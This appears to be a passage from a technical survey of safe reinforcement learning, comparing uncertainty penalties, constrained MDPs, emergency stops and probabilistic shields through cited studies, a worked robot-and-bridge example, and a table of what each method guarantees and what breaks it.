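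Each stop incurs a penalty of c divided by the smallest uncertainty among the available actions. With c = 1, an uncertainty of 0.5 gives a penalty of 2, and an uncertainty of 0.05 gives a penalty of 20. Early in training, the agent makes many unnecessary stops because it is unsure, so the penalty is mild. Later stops are more likely to prevent a real violation. The agent also recalculates old penalties as its estimates improve.

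MASE can handle a budget for a whole episode by using the remaining budget as the threshold. On two Safety Gym tasks with a budget of 20, it stayed within the budget in every episode of training over five runs. Sauté RL exceeded it in some episodes, and CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian exceeded it repeatedly. MASE's final policy earned less reward than the other methods' final policies.

That result depends heavily on the stop. Each step in these tasks has a cost of at most 1, so every action passes the check while at least 1 unit of the budget remains. The agent can therefore run into hazards until the budget is nearly gone, then avoid further cost by resetting the episode.

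### Learning the filter as well

Dyna-SAuR, a method from Eisele and colleagues, requires only a definition of failure and some initial data. Because it does not assume a trusted policy or an emergency stop, it has to learn its own safety filter.

A network takes the current state as input and outputs a boundary between permitted and forbidden actions. If an action is a push between −1 (left) and 1 (right), the network might permit only pushes above 0.5 when the robot is close to falling left, and any push above −0.8 when it is nearly upright. The filter replaces a forbidden action with the nearest permitted one.

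The network learns entirely in the ensemble's simulated runs. It receives 1 point for each step the robot spends in states that are both safe and well predicted. Leaving those states ends the run with a penalty of 1/(1 − γ) points, or 100 when γ = 0.99. A small penalty for forbidding too much keeps the filter from being stricter than necessary. The agent then learns its task with the filter in place, collects real data and retrains the model. As the well-predicted region grows, the next filter can permit more.

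The filter's learned value also indicates how long the filter should keep the robot safe. With γ = 0.99, the highest possible value is 100, and a value of 90 implies an expected time to failure of at least 298 steps for the simulated robot, provided the learned value is accurate. Safety carries over to the real robot only as far as the model is accurate in the region counted as certain, which Eisele and colleagues check by experiment.

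The researchers tested the method on a cart that had to carry a balanced pole to a goal far from any of the initial data. The certain region grew until it reached the goal, and each of the ten training runs had at most one failure. On the simulated walking robot, whose state has 17 variables, performance was good early on but then stopped improving. The researchers conclude that the method doesn't expand its certain region efficiently in high dimensions.

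### When neural networks replace Gaussian processes

The theorems for SBSRL, ActSafe and SOOPER depend on a safe start and on valid uncertainty bounds, while MASE's theorem needs valid bounds and the emergency stop. In high-dimensional tests, the researchers had to replace some of these with approximations:

| Method | What the theorem assumes | What the high-dimensional tests used |
|---|---|---|
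| SBSRL | A policy that is safe under every initially plausible model, and enough samples from a Gaussian process | Recorded data, which in the simulated tasks could come from an unsafe policy, and five neural networks |
| ActSafe | A set of safe policies and calibrated bounds on the dynamics | 200,000 initial steps without a penalty for unsafe behaviour, and an ensemble |
| SOOPER | A conservative policy that is safe under every initially plausible model, and calibrated bounds | A policy trained in a simulator or on recorded data, and an ensemble |
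| MASE | An emergency stop and valid bounds on the cost | Resets in the simulator, and a deep Gaussian process, a layered version of the ordinary kind |

ActSafe's 200,000 warm-up steps made up less than 5% of its training data, and As and colleagues suggest that in the real world they would be supervised. But for a robot that must not crash even once, the purpose of a safe start is to avoid an unprotected warm-up period.

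SBSRL describes its ensemble version as a heuristic that its theorems do not cover. The proof requires at least one sample close to the true dynamics, and five neural networks trained on the same data are not guaranteed to include one. Tests on held-out recordings are of limited help, because the agent widens its permitted region by going slightly beyond the recorded data.

The experiments depart from the theory even in the low-dimensional tests. For the pendulum and the cart, the researchers fixed M at 30 without calculating how many samples the theorem requires, and they enforced the limit through a penalty with a fixed weight. In the main experiments, they drew a new random prediction at every step instead of following one sampled function throughout, a shortcut the theorem does not cover. When they compared this shortcut with the sampling method the theorem covers, neither led to any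 violations.

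## One decision worked through under each method

The following example is invented, with numbers that make the methods disagree. A robot has to reach the far side of a pit. It can take a safe corridor around the pit, for a return of 6, or an untested bridge over it. Crossing the bridge returns 10 and falling off it returns −20. If the chance of a fall is p, the average return from trying the bridge is

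10(1 − p) − 20p = 10 − 30p

The robot has five models of the bridge, all equally credible:

| Model | Chance of a fall | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 |
| B | 1% | 9.7 |
| C | 2% | 9.4 |
| D | 2% | 9.4 |
| E | 25% | 2.5 |

The mean chance of a fall is 6% and the mean return is 8.2. The squared distances of the five returns from 8.2 add up to 40.86, their average is 8.17, and the square root of that is a standard deviation of 2.86. Most of this spread comes from model E. The methods then decide as follows:

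| Method | Calculation | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral planner | Mean return 8.2, above 6 | Bridge |
| Planner that subtracts one standard deviation | 8.2 − 2.86 = 5.34, below 6 | Corridor |
| Worst-case planner | Lowest return 2.5, below 6 | Corridor |
| CMDP with a 5% limit on the expected chance of a fall | 0.05/0.06 = 83% | Bridge on 83% of runs |
| Shield with a 5% threshold on the mean estimate | 6%, above 5% | Corridor |

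The planner with the penalty takes the corridor at any penalty weight above 0.77. With five equally credible models, no model's return can be more than two standard deviations from the mean, so a weight of 2 is always at least as cautious as the worst-case rule. A weight of 1 can be less cautious. Here it gives a penalised value of 5.34, but the true return is only 2.5 if model E is right.

The constrained planner chooses at random between its two routes. *The Multi-Armed Bandit, with Constraints* (2012) cites Feinberg and Rothblum's result that, in a suitable decision problem with W constraints, some optimal policy randomly picks one of W + 1 deterministic policies at the start and then follows it. Here W is 1, so two policies are enough. *Constrained Markov decision processes for response-adaptive procedures in clinical trials* (2024) derives a related limit on randomisation for trials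 that adjust how they assign treatments as results come in.

Drawing lots gives the robot an average return of 7.83 and an estimated fall rate of exactly 5%. But each crossing still carries the full risk, and the 5% is an average over the five models. If model E is right, the robot falls on 21% of runs.

### The same 5% in a shield

The shield and the constrained planner use the same number but reach different decisions because the shield checks a single action, while the constraint applies to the whole policy. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) studies shields that check the probabilities with which an agent intends to act. One design adds up the risk that a policy has taken beyond the safest alternative. For a robot that crosses with probability q, this extra risk is 0.06q, so this shield allows any q up to 83%, just as the CMDP does.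 If the robot proposes to cross 90% of the time, this shield sends it through the corridor every time.

The 5% also has to be an absolute threshold. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, mainly use a relative one, which allows an action only if

δ × (risk of the action) ≤ (lowest risk available in that state)

The corridor has no risk, so for any δ above zero this rule blocks the bridge even if the chance of a fall is one in a million. Heck and colleagues saw this in their experiments, where a risk-free policy always existed and the relative shield allowed no risky choices. Jansen and colleagues mention an absolute threshold as an alternative.

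### A larger prize

If the return for a successful crossing rises from 10 to 30 and nothing else changes, the average return becomes 30 − 50p, or 30, 29.5, 29, 29 and 17.5 under the five models. The mean is 27 and the standard deviation is 4.76, so the penalised value is 22.2. The worst case is 17.5. Both values are far above 6, so both cautious planners cross.

The bridge is no safer than before. The constrained planner still crosses on 83% of runs and the shield still blocks the bridge, because neither safety calculation includes the prize.

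The planner with the penalty switches to the bridge at a prize of about 10.8, and the worst-case planner switches at about 14.7, so both switch before the prize triples. To keep the planner with the penalty in the corridor at a prize of 30, designers would have to raise the penalty weight from just above 0.77 to more than 4.4. The worst-case planner has no penalty weight, so to keep it in the corridor they would have to raise the loss for a fall from 20 to more than 66.

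These numbers are easy to find because the problem is so small. In a real system designers would have to guess them, which is Ray and colleagues' objection to fixed penalties. When the prize goes up, the penalty for a fall at which the two routes are equally good rises from about 37 to 350, and a Lagrangian algorithm would adjust to it without anyone changing the limit.

Designers probably want a limit that ignores the reward if the reward is a faster delivery. If an injured person is waiting on the far side, they might accept a 6% chance of losing the robot, but the shield would block the rescue regardless of its value. The two cautious planners treat a fall as a loss that a large enough reward can outweigh, which is sometimes correct.

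### A risk that all the models agree on

If the prize is 10 again and all five models give a 6% chance of a fall, the mean return is still 8.2, but the standard deviation across models is zero and the worst case is also 8.2. Both cautious planners cross, and the robot falls about once in 17 runs. The constrained planner and the shield behave as they did originally, because they use only the mean estimate, which is still 6%.

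The penalty is now zero, as designed, because no epistemic uncertainty remains. The known risk still affects the decision, but only through the reward, where a fall is 30 points worse than a crossing. With these rewards, the bridge has a higher expected score than the corridor for any known risk below 13.3%. To make the planner switch at 5%, designers would have to make a fall lose 70 points instead of 20.

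Learning can therefore make a cautious agent fall more often. Suppose the robot starts with the original five models, and engineers then test the bridge thoroughly and find that the risk is 6%. Before the tests, the cautious planners never crossed, so they never fell. Afterwards they cross and fall on 6% of runs, and their average return rises from 6 to 8.2.

A planner that instead penalized the spread of outcomes would take the corridor, even with more data. The return from a single crossing has a standard deviation of 30 × √(0.06 × 0.94), or 7.1, and subtracting this would lower the bridge's value to about 1.1.

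### Models that are wrong together

For the last change, let the five models put the chance of a fall at 0, 0, 1%, 1% and 1%, when the true chance is 25%. This could happen if they all learned from recordings of a much lighter robot. The mean estimate is 0.6%, and every method that relies on these models crosses:

- The mean return is 9.82, so the risk-neutral planner crosses.
- The standard deviation is 0.15, which leaves a penalised value of 9.67.
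- The worst case is 9.7.
- The expected chance of a fall is far below 5%, so the constrained planner crosses on every run and the shield allows it.

Enforcing the 5% limit under each model separately doesn't help either, since the highest estimate from any model is 1%. The true return is 2.5, less than half the corridor's, and the robot falls in one run in four.

Increasing the penalty is impractical because the planner would choose the corridor only if the weight exceeded 26, and nothing in the models' predictions indicates that it needs to be that large. The models overestimate the return by 7.32, about fifty times their spread of 0.15.

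A shield can protect the robot if its model doesn't rely on the recordings and includes the worst case. Suppose an engineer doesn't trust the recordings and specifies only that the risk of a fall is between 0 and 25%. A shield that uses the top of this range blocks the bridge. An absolute shield doesn't need a probability and blocks the bridge if the engineer lists a fall as a possible outcome.

The protection comes from the engineer's range, and a worst-case planner using the same range would also take the corridor. But a prize of 15 would be enough to change the planner's decision, while the shield's decision does not depend on the prize.

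A shield that learned its probabilities from the same recordings would let the robot cross. Jansen and colleagues' shield for Pac-Man, for instance, uses a model of the ghosts' movements learned by observing the ghosts in small mazes. Supplying a separate model is extra work for the engineer, but it gives someone a reason to think about falls before the first crossing. If the engineer is too pessimistic, however, and the true risk is 0.1%, the shield blocks the crossing and the robot gets a return of 6 instead of 9.97.

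### Before the first crossing

An untested bridge is most dangerous while the robot is still learning about it, so it matters whether a guarantee covers training. If the 5% limit has to hold under each of the original five models, a robot that can choose its route at random can cross on at most 0.05/0.25 = 20% of runs. Its average return drops to 6.44, but its fall rate stays within the limit even if model E is correct. A robot that can't choose at random has to stay in the corridor.

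*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* enforces its limit in this stricter way. In the bridge example, a rule based on the mean can allow a dangerous crossing after very little evidence. Suppose engineers send the robot across twice on a safety rope and it doesn't fall. By Bayes' rule, the credibility of model E drops from 20% to 12.6%, and the mean chance of a fall drops from 6% to 4.2%. The shield would now let the robot cross without the rope. Yet if model E is right, the robot had a 56% chance of crossing safely both times. It would take eleven safe crossings in a row to bring that probability below 5%.

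For constrained training, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, prove how far a single update can overshoot the limit. The excess is at most

√(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

where δ limits how much the policy may change, and ε is the largest change in expected future cost that the new policy's choice of action can cause in any state. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 1,400ε. If a fall costs 1 and ends the run, the expected cost can never exceed 1 anyway, so the bound is uninformative unless ε is below about 0.0007. Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that never exceeds the limit, but its steps can be very small when γ is close to 1, so the practical algorithm doesn't use it.

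Shields work from the first step, but allowing some risk creates a difficulty that absolute shields don't have. Suppose a coin toss sends the robot to one of two bridges, each with a 10% risk of falling and a safe corridor beside it, and the limit is 5%. A robot that would cross only one of the bridges falls on 5% of runs, while a robot that would cross either falls on 10%. The shield has no information about what the robot would have done at the other bridge. If it allows both crossings, a robot that would cross either bridge exceeds the limit, and if it blocks one, it interferes with a robot that would cross only that bridge and was within the limit. Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are problems in which no shield can both guarantee the limit and leave every safe policy alone.

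The method therefore builds shields that give up some permissiveness. It starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then adds choices one at a time from a log of the agent's behaviour. It keeps an addition only if the riskiest policy the shield would then allow still meets the limit.

In one test, an agent managed a device's power supply under a failure limit of 1%. Without a shield, it failed on 47.9% of runs. A shield with a fixed threshold for each action blocked nothing, so the failure rate stayed at 47.9%. The shield built from a log reduced the failure rate to 1% and allowed 79.2% of the agent's choices, slightly more than the 77.1% allowed by an absolute shield.

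A shield can also fail if it doesn't look far enough ahead. Jansen and colleagues' Pac-Man shield looked ten steps ahead. Over 300 training games in a small maze with one ghost, it raised the share of wins from 4% to 84%. In a larger maze with three ghosts, the share rose only from 1% to 7%, because ten steps were too few to keep Pac-Man from being surrounded.

The main families of methods compare as follows. The promises hold only under the listed assumptions, which practical versions often meet only approximately:

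| Method | What it promises | Assumptions | Is training covered? | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty penalty while acting | No bound on harm | Disagreement is larger where predictions are worse | No guarantee, though tests showed fewer dangerous crashes | Models that are wrong together; a large reward |
| Uncertainty penalty on recorded data | True return at least as high as the penalised return | The penalty covers the effect of every model error | The agent takes no real actions while it learns | Shared model errors; harm missing from the reward |
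| Worst-case planning | True return at least as high as the worst-case value | The true environment is in the set | Only the return, and only if the set is valid from the start | A set that is too small; a reward that outweighs the harm |
| Asking a mentor | A low probability that the agent causes a catastrophe | A safe mentor, and models or similarities that carry over to new situations | Yes | A mentor who makes mistakes or responds too late |
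| Uncertainty about the reward | No bound on harm | Some candidate reward penalises the harm | No | Candidates that all miss the same harm |
| Large fixed penalty for failure | The optimal policy avoids failure | Failure is avoidable, and comes soon once it is inevitable | No | Failures that the agent needs in order to learn |
| CMDP | Average cost within a limit | An exact solution and a correct cost function | Not in general; CPO bounds the excess at each update | Estimation errors; rare, severe failures that an average hides |
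| Absolute shield | No failures | A safe start and a model that includes every possible outcome | Yes | A missing outcome; too many states to compute |
| Shield with a threshold for each action | A limit on the risk of each action, not of the whole run | Correct probabilities | Yes, one action at a time | Small risks that add up; a short horizon |
| Shield with a risk budget | A limit on the probability of failure in each run | Correct probabilities | Yes, one run at a time | Wrong probabilities |
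| Limit enforced under every plausible model | Average cost within a limit in every episode, with high probability | A safe starting policy and valid bounds on model error | Yes | Neural networks whose errors exceed the bounds |
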